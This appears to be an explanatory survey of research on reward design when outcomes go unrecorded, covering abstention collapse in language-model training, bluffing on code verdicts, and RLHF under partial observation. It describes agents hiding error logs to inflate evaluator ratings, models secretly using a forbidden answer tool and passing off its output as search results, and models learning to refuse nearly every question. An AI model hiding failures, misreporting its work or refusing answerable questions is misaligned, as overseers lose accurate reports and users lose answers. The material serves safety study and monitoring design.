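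The remedy gives every ending the same reward, which is a problem when an episode can end in more than one way. In one of Jena and colleagues' tests, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends when the blue door opens, even if the red one is still closed. An agent can collect the reward for finishing by going straight to the blue door. In tests like this, agents trained with either the remedy or the negative formula settled on inferior policies.

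Jena and colleagues instead used log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is positive for steps that resemble the expert's and negative for others. This reward did better when there were several endings, but their argument for it assumes a perfect discriminator. Kostrikov and colleagues had already pointed out that early in training, when the agent is easy to tell from the expert, this formula gives mostly negative rewards and so encourages agents to end episodes early.

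#### The same zero in the theory of ideal agents

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, proved a similar result about AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that considers every computable environment it might be in. No computer could run AIXI, but theorists use it to study how very capable agents would behave. Its probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs that represent these environments stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, after which it no longer observes or acts.

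Expected reward is the sum of each reward multiplied by its probability, so the missing probability adds nothing to it. Martin and colleagues proved that an agent therefore behaves exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. They also showed that an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards lie between 0 and 1, and seeks it if all rewards are negative.

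*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an environment where the reversal is easy to calculate. At each step, a safe action earns 1. A risky action earns 2 but has a 50% chance of ending the episode before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half at the first step, a quarter at the second, and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + …) = 2/3, so the agent plays safe. Subtracting 3 from both rewards makes playing safe worth −2 and taking the risk worth −1/3, so the agent takes the risk. If neither action could end the episode, the subtraction would not change the agent's choice.

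Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have a reason to shut itself down once it became capable enough, though they admit it would be dangerous in its own way.

AIXI also learns only from the steps it survives. Suppose it is unsure whether each step carries a 10% risk of death or none. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the risky hypothesis by 0.9, so after 20 steps they have fallen to about an eighth of their original value. This happens even if the risk is real, because death is the only event that could correct the belief, and it would also end the agent's learning.

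Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the shortfall should count as death. A program that stops making predictions may be a poor predictor, in which case the shortfall represents ignorance about what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the shortfall tends to match a real chance of death. If it doesn't, whether AIXI seeks or avoids death would have little to do with actual danger.

### Paying a model to say "I don't know"

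If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right beats *abstention*, which means declining to answer. Developers who want fewer confident errors can charge λ points for a wrong answer and still pay 0 for abstaining. The expected score for answering is then

*p* − λ(1 − *p*),

which is positive when *p* > λ/(1 + λ). Chow published this rule in 1970. With λ = 1, a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 9, more than 90%. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) suggests λ = 1 for homework help and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which would require 99% confidence.

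An abstention leaves the evaluator with no answer to grade, so a fixed reward for abstaining gives the model, by design, an incentive to go unrecorded. This makes sense when users would rather hear "I don't know" than risk a wrong answer, provided that training stops increasing abstention at the threshold. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) showed that training can instead lead a model to abstain on nearly everything.

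#### How a model stops answering

Suppose a model gets 90% right on the easy half of its training questions and 20% right on the hard half. If λ is 4.5, the threshold is 82%. Answering an easy question earns 0.9 − 4.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 points on average, and answering a hard one earns 0.2 − 4.5 × 0.8 = −3.4. The best policy answers only the easy questions and averages 0.225 points. Answering everything averages −1.475, and abstaining on everything averages 0.

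A model's tendency to answer depends partly on parameters that all questions share, so training it not to answer hard questions also discourages it from answering easy ones. The hard questions have a much stronger effect here because the penalty for a wrong answer is so large.

The easy questions could still pull the model back later, but the pull weakens as answers become rare. Let P be the probability of answering, which the model computes from an internal number *v* as P = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*v*</sup>). If answering is worth *m* points on average, the expected score is P*m*, and its gradient with respect to *v* is

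P(1 − P)*m*.

The factor P(1 − P) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. A model that has almost stopped answering therefore learns very little from the questions it should answer.

Developers often add a *KL penalty*, which penalises a model for moving away from its original behaviour, expecting it to prevent this kind of drift. Che and colleagues found that the penalty's pull on *v* is proportional to P(1 − P)(*v* − *v*<sub>0</sub>), where *v*<sub>0</sub> is the starting value. The reward's pull also contains the factor P(1 − P), so the two weaken together. The average reward climbs from −1.475 towards 0, which would look like steady progress to a developer who watched only the reward.

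#### The experiment and its control

Che and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. They limited the first token of each response to two options, one that began an answer and one that refused, so they could read the exact probability of answering. They then tracked 500 questions that the model usually got right and that were not part of the training.

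The median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs. The model could still answer them correctly 94–97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer.

The control runs used the same KL penalty and random numbers, but had no reward signal on the questions that the model usually got wrong. The median stayed at 1.000 in all three. This is strong evidence that training on the hard questions caused the refusals on the easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient was zero on a test batch, compared with a magnitude of 108 in the control.

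These runs used a training method that compares each response with the average of the others. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which Che and colleagues showed can cancel the penalty that the developer chose. Suppose one response in a group of *G* is an answer with reward *r* and the rest are abstentions worth 0. The mean is *r*/*G* and the standard deviation is |*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*, so the answer's advantage is

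(*r* − *r*/*G*) / (|*r*|√(*G* − 1)/*G*) = ±√(*G* − 1).

If only one of eight responses gives an answer, it gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever λ is. While answers are this rare, training weights right and wrong answers equally, so the confidence threshold for answering becomes 50%. A developer who chose λ = 9 to require 90% confidence would then be encouraging the model to answer questions it has only a 60% chance of getting right.

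#### When the collapse happens

Che and colleagues' theory requires three conditions. Answering every question must lose points on average, the decision to answer must depend on a limited set of features shared across questions, and the model must be able to abstain during training. Removing any one prevents the collapse in the class of models they analysed. For example, a model with a separate adjustable number for each question would learn something close to Chow's rule.

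They built their training questions to meet the first condition, so the experiment doesn't show how often the collapse would happen in ordinary training. But the condition is not unusual. They cite a 2025 test of factual knowledge, scored with λ = 1, where at least 33 of somewhat more than 36 public models scored below zero.

The collapse is also not always permanent. In a single run with a seven-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering fell within ten steps, stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 more, and then returned to 1.0 by about step 7,900. The average reached only 0.65, so the model was still refusing many questions. The smaller models did not recover within 8,000 steps. Few developers would continue a run for thousands of steps after the model had stopped answering.

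Other researchers have trained models with λ = 1 and seen no collapse. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained two eight-billion-parameter models on 656 questions, and compared the standard reward with a version that favours abstention more when most of a model's attempts at a question are wrong. With the standard reward, one of the models was still 67% accurate on a broad test of when to abstain. Pan and colleagues ran each method only once, for 20 steps, but the collapse in Che and colleagues' experiment took only 10 steps.

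Che and colleagues offer two explanations for such successes. At λ = 1, dividing by the standard deviation can't distort the penalty, because the penalty it substitutes is also 1. The training questions may also have been easy enough that answering earned a higher average reward than staying silent. In the example with easy and hard questions, lowering λ from 4.5 to 1 raises the average reward for answering everything from −1.475 to +0.1, which removes the overall push towards silence.

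#### Two repairs

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training altogether. The model must answer every question and report its confidence *c*, a number from 0 to 1. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − *c*)².

When people use the model, a simple program replaces any answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ) with "I don't know". During training the model can't avoid being graded, so premise 2 of the argument, that behaviour affects what gets recorded, no longer holds.

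The squared term makes honest confidence the best report. If the model is right with probability *q*, the expected reward changes with *c* at the rate 2(*q* − *c*), which is zero only at *c* = *q* and depends only on the gap between them, even near 0 or 1. But the squared term alone can reward ignorance. Without the αY term, the expected reward for honest confidence is 1 − *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.76 if the model gets 40% of questions right and 0.91 if it gets 10% right. The model would therefore gain by getting worse at hard questions and reporting lower confidence. Adding αY with α above 1 removes this incentive.

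With α = 2, the share of questions the small model would answer in use rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A single run with the larger model ended with 98% of questions answered and 94% accuracy. The researchers read the confidence from the network's internal activity with a simple trained formula, so they haven't shown that the repair works when a model states its confidence in words.

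Some agents need to learn a safe fallback during training, such as restoring the original database if their edits go wrong. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, studied this with a maze in which the reward was 1 for reaching the goal, *c* for reaching an easy safe square, and 0 for hitting a wall or running out of time. With GRPO and *c* = 0.4, the agent learned within a few training steps to go to the safe square every time, although every maze had a solution. The same happened with a similar method at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 the agent stopped using the safe square. They found that training worked when *c* was below the agent's current success rate, as the fixed-payment threshold predicts.

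Their repair changes what training maximizes. Instead of expected reward, it uses

(1 − *c*) log(chance of success) + *c* log(chance of avoiding error).

The logarithm of a small probability changes quickly, so successes count for more when they are rare. Suppose *c* is 0.4 and, in eight attempts, an agent succeeds once, ends on the safe square five times and fails twice. The average reward is 0.375, so ordinary training gives the safe square a positive advantage of 0.4 − 0.375 = 0.025. Under Arora and colleagues' method, the success gets an advantage of 0.54, the safe square −0.06 and a failure −0.13. The agent learns to prefer the safe square to failing, but does not learn to settle for the safe square as long as some of its attempts succeed.

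They also used the method to train language models to abstain on mathematics. On AIME problems, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points, compared with a model rewarded only for right answers. The training reward can therefore still include abstention, as long as it is not a plain average that gives abstaining a fixed value.

### Verdicts that nobody can check

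A fixed reward can also favor a bad result when a test has nothing to examine. In one story that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers used digital evolution to repair a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. Evolution produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched a set of target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring function then gave perfect marks to it and all the other programs.

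The researchers could have caught the empty list by also checking that the output contained the original numbers. Some claims are harder to check. A test can show that a program has a bug by making it fail, but passing any number of tests doesn't show that it has none. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied what happens when a reward has to pay for such a claim anyway. They showed a model a short Python function and asked whether it was correct, with these payments:

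| The model's verdict | If the function has a bug | If the function is correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct" | *b* | *b* |
| "Buggy", with an input that should make it fail | *r* if the input works, 0 if not | 0 |

If the function has a bug, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. Looking for the bug earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate at finding inputs that expose it. Honesty therefore earns more on average when *pr* > *b*. One of the paper's models had a success rate of 0.735, so if a bluff earns 1 point, an input that exposes the bug must earn more than 1.36. Setting *b* to zero would remove the reward for bluffing, but the model would then have no reason to call any function correct.

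Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs used a puzzle in Datalog, a simple logic language, where the model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. A program can check both verdicts, but they gave a reward of *b* for an unproved "yes" to imitate the situation with code. They also tested two models on code and one on abstaining on school mathematics problems. They defined collapse as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time when it was correct. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run that started with *pr*/*b* above 1 ended in collapse.

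The abstention test fits the same formula. Adding λ to every reward gives λ for abstaining, 1 + λ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ. If the ratio is below 1, answering every question loses points on average, which is Che and colleagues' first condition for collapse. Bottman and Oblomkov's model stopped answering at a ratio of 0.78 and kept answering at 0.94.

#### Why checking matters below the threshold

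That last run survived slightly below the threshold, and so did several on Datalog. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to two competing effects of training. When the ratio is below 1, training makes bluffs more common, but it also makes the model better at honest attempts, since an honest attempt is rewarded only if it works. If *p* rises enough before honest attempts disappear, *pr* exceeds *b* and they become more common again. If they disappear first, the model can no longer get better at them.

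They tested this explanation with a lottery that paid *r* for an honest verdict with a probability equal to the model's original success rate, whether or not the evidence was valid. At the start, the checker and the lottery paid the same on average, but only the checker rewarded improvement. At a ratio of 0.95, all four checked runs fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to 68–85%, as *p* rose from 0.77 to about 0.86. Every lottery run collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five checked runs and no lottery runs survived.

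The race might also explain results from *Honesty over Accuracy*, where one penalty made a model abstain too often for a while and a harsher one made it abstain on everything. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest this explanation but didn't run a lottery on abstention, so it remains a guess.

#### Paying too little at first, and paying too much

In runs just above the threshold, honesty fell before it rose. Learning to say "correct" about correct functions also makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones. At the start, the incentive for honesty must therefore outweigh this push as well as the reward for bluffing. Bottman and Oblomkov write the condition as *pr*/*b* > 1 + κ, using a version of *p* that gives more weight to cases where the model is still undecided. The term κ is the strength of the push from correct functions, and it shrinks as the model learns to call them correct.

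For code, 1 + κ was initially about 2.1. At a ratio of 1.25, one model's honesty on buggy functions dropped to 26% within ten steps and then nearly to zero, and it was still recovering when training ended. After ten steps of training on buggy functions alone, the same model's honesty was 92%. But by step 30 it called every correct function buggy, whereas before training it had recognized 80% of them as correct.

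Rewarding honesty too heavily caused a milder form of the same error. At a ratio of 2, both code models recognized correct functions about as often after training as before. At a ratio of 3, the share they recognized fell from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other. There was only one run of each kind, but the researchers' measurements had predicted this damage above a ratio of about 2.2. On code, then, almost no ratio makes honesty rise from the start without also teaching the model to report bugs in correct functions.

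Their solution is to start with a high reward and then lower it. While *pr*/*b* is high, the model gets better at honest attempts and also masters the cases where the other verdict is right. The developer can lower the reward once the new success rate is high enough to keep *pr*/*b* above 1. On a harder Datalog puzzle, they first rewarded only proved verdicts, which raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to rewards that gave a ratio of 0.92 at the original success rate and 1.07 at the new one. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. Three runs that used those rewards from the start fell to 4–15% honest and ended at 20–47%.

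The generous phase seems to work partly because of the checker. When the checker decided the generous payments on an easier puzzle, the model stayed 89–99% honest after the cut. When a lottery decided them instead, *p* did not improve, and the model fell to 29% honest after the same cut before recovering to 83%. Each of these schedules had only one run, and all the models had fewer than four billion parameters, so the size of the benefit is uncertain for larger models.

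## When the evaluator guesses what was not seen

In Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, an unproved verdict of "correct" earned the same reward whatever anyone thought of it. But a person rating an agent's work usually guesses what happened in the parts they couldn't see, and rates that. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) recount a 2017 example in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers believed it was holding the ball and gave it a good rating.

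When the evaluator guesses what it did not see, it scores unrecorded cases by its own belief about what happened. The agent can exploit that belief by choosing what the evaluator sees.

### Training on what the evaluator believes

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of attempts at a task, a program infers a reward from their choices, and training maximizes that reward. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when people see only part of each attempt.

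Let *G*(*s*) be the true return of an attempt *s*, meaning the total value to the evaluator of everything that happened in it. The standard model assumes that an evaluator who sees everything prefers *s* to *s*′ with probability

σ(β(*G*(*s*) − *G*(*s*′))), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>).

The bigger the difference, the more reliably the evaluator picks the better attempt, and β sets how reliable the evaluator is overall. With enough comparisons, the program can recover *G* up to a constant that doesn't affect which policy is best.

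Now suppose the evaluator sees only an observation *o*, such as a log file. They have a belief *B*(*s* | *o*), the probability that attempt *s* took place given that they saw *o*, and they judge the attempt by its expected return under that belief:

*G*<sub>obs</sub> = the sum over all attempts *s* of *B*(*s* | *o*) × *G*(*s*).

A program that assumes the evaluator saw everything will infer *G*<sub>obs</sub> instead of *G*. *J*(π) is the average true return of a policy π, and *J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) is the average return the evaluator believes the policy earns. Lang and colleagues proved that RLHF selects the policy with the highest *J*<sub>obs</sub> if comparisons are unlimited and the same events always produce the same observation.

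The two averages are equal if the evaluator knows the agent's policy exactly and reasons about it perfectly. Such an evaluator could calculate the policy's average return without observing anything. But in the model, the evaluator's belief stays fixed while training changes the policy. The company with 100 jobs made a similar mistake when it applied weights from one policy's log to another policy.

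### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The *overestimation error* of an attempt is the amount by which *G*<sub>obs</sub> exceeds *G*, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which *G* exceeds *G*<sub>obs</sub>, or zero. If *E*⁺(π) and *E*⁻(π) are the averages of these errors under a policy, then

*J*<sub>obs</sub>(π) = *J*(π) + *E*⁺(π) − *E*⁻(π).

Lang and colleagues use the two errors to define two faults, each relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

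- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> than the reference policy.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if it has a lower underestimation error but a lower *J* than the reference policy.

Correcting an evaluator who underestimates you is usually good, but it can take too much time. Lang and colleagues give the example of a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it documenting last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

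They proved that if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best, and would not select the truly best one, then the selected policy has at least one of these faults. The selected policy has a higher *J*<sub>obs</sub> but a lower *J* than the truly best one. By the equation, its *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ must then be larger, so its *E*⁺ is higher or its *E*⁻ is lower.

### When the log shows no errors

In the first of two worked examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator sees only the log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running calculations on graphics cards. A successful installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also try with error messages turned off, so that a success appears in the log but a failure leaves no trace. The evaluator dislikes hidden failures more than visible ones, so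 a hidden failure subtracts 5 + *r*.

If the log shows the driver and nothing about CUDA, either the agent stopped or it hid a failure. Let *h* be the evaluator's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure. They then value the silent log at

(1 − *h*) × 1 + *h* × (1 − 5 − *r*) = 1 − *h*(5 + *r*).

A log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore looks better than showing it when 1 − *h*(5 + *r*) is above −4, or

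*h* < 5/(5 + *r*).

The agent does better by showing its errors only when the evaluator's suspicion that silence hides a failure rises above this switching point, which is 83% if *r* is 1 and 20% if *r* is 20. The penalty has no effect without this suspicion, because the evaluator can't deduct points for a failure they don't think happened.

The next table gives the value of each policy in the evaluator's eyes when *r* is 1:

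| Chance that CUDA installs | Suspicion *h* | Stop | Install, errors shown | Install, errors hidden | RLHF selects | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −2.0 | 3.5 | 4.5 | Errors hidden | Errors shown |
| 50% | 90% | −4.4 | 3.5 | 3.3 | Errors shown | Errors shown |
| 10% | 50% | −2.0 | −2.5 | −0.7 | Errors hidden | Stop |
| 10% | 90% | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 | Errors shown | Stop |

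In the first row, hiding errors lowers the true return from 3.5 to 3.0 but raises the apparent return to 4.5. This is deceptive inflation, and the second row shows that a more suspicious evaluator would prevent it.

When the installation will probably fail, the agent should stop after the driver, for a true return of 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which a suspicious evaluator marks down. In the last row, the agent therefore tries to show that it isn't hiding anything by attempting an installation that has a 90% chance of failing, which is an example of overjustification. Lang and colleagues found that if the chance of success is above zero but below one third, RLHF won't select the best policy at any level of suspicion. Attempting the installation with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, because it leads to either the same silent log or a visible success.

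Training can also make the evaluator's estimate of *h* outdated. Once the agent in the first row always hides its errors, every silent log conceals a failure, so the correct value is 100%, not 50%.

### When the agent adds logging at a cost

In the second example, the agent installs Python, which earns 1 point, and can then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5 points and failure subtracts 1. This time the default log shows only errors, so a successful installation looks the same as stopping after Python. The agent can turn on detailed logging to prove that it succeeded, but the evaluator dislikes the extra text and subtracts *r* points.

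Let *t* be the evaluator's trust, the probability they give to a successful installation when the log is silent. Stopping after Python then looks as if it is worth 1 + 5*t*. If *p* is the chance of success, an attempt with detailed logging is worth 1 + *p*(5 − *r*) − (1 − *p*). The agent does better in the evaluator's eyes by stopping when

*t* > (*p*(6 − *r*) − 1)/5.

With *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 1, the switching point is 30%. If trust is 90%, the agent stops after Python and the evaluator values its work at 5.5 points, when it is really worth 1. If trust is 10%, the agent installs NumPy with detailed logging, for a return of 2.5.

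The best policy is to install NumPy with the default log, which has a true return of 3. RLHF doesn't select it at any level of trust, because half of these attempts end in a visible failure, while stopping adds nothing to the log. Making the evaluator more suspicious replaces one fault with the other. Suspicion helps more in the disclosure games that economists study, where an agent can prove a good result without lowering its payoff.

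### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and colleagues checked these results with a simulated evaluator. They fitted a reward to the evaluator's choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible attempts, then computed the policy that maximized this reward. As they varied the penalty and the evaluator's belief, the policy in the CUDA example switched exactly where the formula predicted. The NumPy results also matched, except at four settings. The simulation confirms the algebra but does not measure how suspicious real evaluators are.

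They then gave the learning program the evaluator's belief so that it could infer the true return from the choices. They tried this on the first and last rows of the CUDA table and on the NumPy example with trust at 90% and 10%. Standard RLHF had selected an inferior policy in all four cases, but with this information the program found the best policy in three of them.

It failed on the first row of the table, where the agent kept hiding its errors. A successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether error messages were on or off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success. If the evaluator thinks both are equally likely, a reward that gives 10 extra points to one and takes 10 from the other fits the choices as well as the true one. A program that infers the reward from these choices may therefore infer one that favors turning error messages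 off. Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty *ambiguity*, and more feedback of the same kind does not remove it. The last row of the table has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the good result there to luck.

The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The program can use the evaluator's judgments of other logs to work out the value of stopping, then use the known level of trust to calculate the value of a silent success.

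Even when there is no ambiguity, someone has to tell the program what the evaluator believes. Lang and colleagues proved that in that case, a small error in the assumed belief causes only a small error in the inferred return. But they doubt that people have a probability in mind for every possible sequence of events on a computer. Lang and Forré instead describe a belief as a list of features that the evaluator thinks are present, such as "valid code" or "security vulnerability".

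Suppose a reviewer overlooks a vulnerability in some code and gives it 1 point as ordinary valid code. If she never notices a vulnerability in anything she reviews, her ratings contain no information about how much she minds them, and a program could even infer that she likes them. Now suppose she notices a vulnerability in other valid code and gives it −3. The program can infer from the difference that a vulnerability she notices lowers her rating by 4 points, and so correct her first rating from 1 to −3.

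This correction works even though the reviewer still misreads the first piece of code, but the program needs information about both what she noticed and what was actually there. Lang and Forré suggest that large general-purpose models could adequately approximate this information. Their paper is theoretical, so whether they would do this well enough is an open question.

A correct account of what the evaluator saw may also not be enough. *RLHS* (2025) points out that Lang and colleagues' model covers only the interaction, not what happens to users who later act on what an AI system told them.

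### Tests on language models

Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who were short of time or expertise into thinking the models' answers and programs were better than they were.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, measured how training on visible results changes what a model does out of sight. They used GRPO to train three models of four to eight billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. The models also had access to a forbidden tool that revealed the correct answers. The reward depended on the final answer and not on how the model found it, which amounts to assuming that every right answer came from an honest search.

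Before training, the models used the forbidden tool on fewer than 1% of questions. Afterwards, they used it on more than 99%, and the share they answered correctly without it fell from 16–33% to zero. On 5–15% of questions, they also presented the tool's output as ordinary search results.

This shows that training can lead a model to find a hidden shortcut and depend on it completely, but not how often such shortcuts arise, because the researchers supplied this one. Li and colleagues write that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all their tasks, but their results don't support this. In a role-playing task where the model had something to hide from a user, the deception rate rose from 88% to 93% for one model but fell from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31% for the other two.

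As a remedy, the researchers give a second model, the monitor, the full record of what the agent did and train it to find deception. A third model checks the monitor's claims against the record, and the agent loses reward for each confirmed claim. The penalty has to be larger than what the agent gains from the evaluator's mistaken belief. With this system, all three agents stopped using the forbidden tool and answered 38% to 47% of questions correctly without it. When the researchers left the monitor untrained, the agents used the tool on 25% to 97% of questions.

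A monitor with only three billion parameters worked about as well on the largest agent, which is encouraging for supervising systems more capable than their monitors. The approach replaces the evaluator's guess with a record of the agent's actions, so the quality of that record limits how well it works.

### When a helpful assistant withholds observations

Both faults that Lang and colleagues describe leave the evaluator worse off. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) showed that an assistant can also have good reasons to hide things. They studied *assistance games*, in which a human and an assistant receive the same reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it.

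An assistant *interferes with observations* if it takes an action that gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. One signal carries less information than another if somebody could produce it from the other without knowing anything more about the world, for example by crossing lines off a list.

Sharing the human's reward often makes an assistant more open. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, logging is off and CUDA has a 50% chance of installing. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 point if CUDA is installed and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment would lose half a point on average, so she doesn't run it and earns nothing. If the assistant turns logging on, she runs it only when CUDA has installed and earns half a point on average. The best assistant therefore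 reveals its errors, because its reward depends on how good her decision is, not on her opinion of its work.

#### To pass on what only the assistant knows

Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, and the assistant knows which ones will work with her other software. If two of the five available versions will work and she picks at random from the full list, she has a 40% chance of choosing one that works. If the assistant removes the other three, she is certain to choose one that works. Emmons and colleagues proved that when the assistant has no other way to tell her which versions work, every optimal solution to this game involves interfering with what she sees.

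This incentive disappears if the assistant knows nothing that the human doesn't, or if it can send her unlimited messages without using any time or effort. Real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them, so some of the incentive may remain.

The human can also learn from what is missing. If she knows that the assistant removes only versions that won't work, she learns more from the short list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies and prove that every assistance game has an optimal solution without interference in this broader sense.

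In a simulation with five products, the human saw one component of each product's value, and the assistant saw the other component for some of them. The assistant could hide products before the human chose. When it had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average payoff. The best number of products to hide increased as the assistant knew more, but hiding too many left the human's information unused.

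#### To find out what the human wants

In another example, the human picks one of two computers for a job, and the assistant must later pick one for her. She cares a lot about whether a computer is built around a graphics processor or an ordinary one, and a little about which company made the ordinary processor. If both computers have ordinary processors, her choice shows only the minor preference. The assistant can make one look like it is built around a graphics processor and see which she picks.

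Her favourite is worth 1 point now and 10 points later. If each preference is equally likely, an honest display earns 1 point now and an average of 5 later. The false display earns an average of 0.5 now, because she no longer knows which processor she is getting, but the full 10 later.

This is the hardest of the three cases to distinguish from deception, because the assistant shows her something false. It can arise even if the assistant has no private information and can send her messages. The incentive disappears if she can also send messages telling the assistant what she prefers. In theory, she could instead use her choice between the two ordinary processors as a code for her preference about graphics machines, but few people would think to do this. Emmons and colleagues note that asking her before every decision would be tiresome if there were many.

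#### To make a decision easier

Extra information can also make an imperfect decision-maker choose worse. Suppose the human must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability. A short summary tells her which setting is better, and a long manual also tells her by how much. She chooses by the same formula as the evaluators in RLHF, so she makes more mistakes when the options are close in value.

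With β = 1, she earns an average of 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary presents every choice as 4 points against 0, so she rarely picks the worse setting. The manual shows her when the difference is only 1 point, and in those cases she picks the worse setting 27% of the time.

This incentive does not require private information or a lack of messages. It disappears if the human always picks the option she expects to be better, or if her choices are close to random. With β = 0.1, for example, the manual is better, at 2.60 points against 2.39. The gain at β = 1 is less than 2% and depends on the formula for her mistakes. The calculation does not include the manual's length, so the example is weak evidence that people choose better from short summaries.

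#### Which omissions should count against an agent

In all three cases, hiding something leads to a better outcome for the human, so none of them is an example of the incentive to go unrecorded, as defined at the start. A rule that punished every hidden observation would punish the assistant that removed the unusable versions of CUDA. It would also discourage ordinary summaries, since any summary leaves something out.

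But the argument assumes that the assistant already shares the human's goals, and RLHF with partial observations does not reliably produce such an assistant. The human also can't tell from a shortened list whether the assistant removed the versions that wouldn't work or the ones that would have taken it longer to install. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose any interference and let users override it. For example, an assistant that removes three versions from a list could say so and offer to show them.

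## Assuming the worst about unrecorded cases

An evaluator who sees a log with no errors has to judge how likely it is that a failure went unrecorded. The evaluator can avoid that judgement by assigning every unrecorded case the lowest outcome it could have had. An agent then gains nothing by hiding a case, because the assigned outcome is never higher than the actual one. The resulting score is the lower of Manski's two bounds. Developers who mark truncated responses as wrong are using this rule.

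Under this rule, policy B in the 100-job example would gain from recording the 6 successes among its 30 hidden jobs. It would have no reason to record the other 24, because a failure scores 0 whether recorded or hidden. The company would probably learn most from the logs of those failures, and to get them it has to score a missing job slightly below a recorded failure.

The company must also know that there were 100 jobs, because if the agent can keep a job off the list, the company has no blank to score.

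### How silence comes to mean the worst

People can come to assume the worst about silence without any rule, just by asking why something is missing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it to buyers at no cost. The seller may stay silent but may not lie.

Suppose five suppliers have products with test scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Each supplier can publish its score or stay silent. Buyers know the five scores but not which supplier has which, and they pay a silent supplier a price equal to its expected score.

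| Scores of the silent suppliers | What buyers expect from silence | Who gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 50 | 70 and 90 |
| 10, 30, 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 10, 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 10 | 10 | nobody |

The best suppliers publish first, which lowers what buyers expect from the rest, so the next best publish too. Economists call this *unraveling*. The last supplier gains nothing by publishing, but buyers can by then infer its score from the fact that it hasn't published.

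Grossman's example is a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". If the seller says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. The argument works even for a monopolist whom buyers will never deal with again.

In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. His proof uses averages instead of rounds. Buyers understand how salesmen behave, so their estimates are right on average. A salesman can always show everything, so no salesman accepts an estimate below what the full data would support. Since no estimate is too low and the average is right, no estimate can be too high. Milgrom describes the buyer's attitude as "extreme skepticism".

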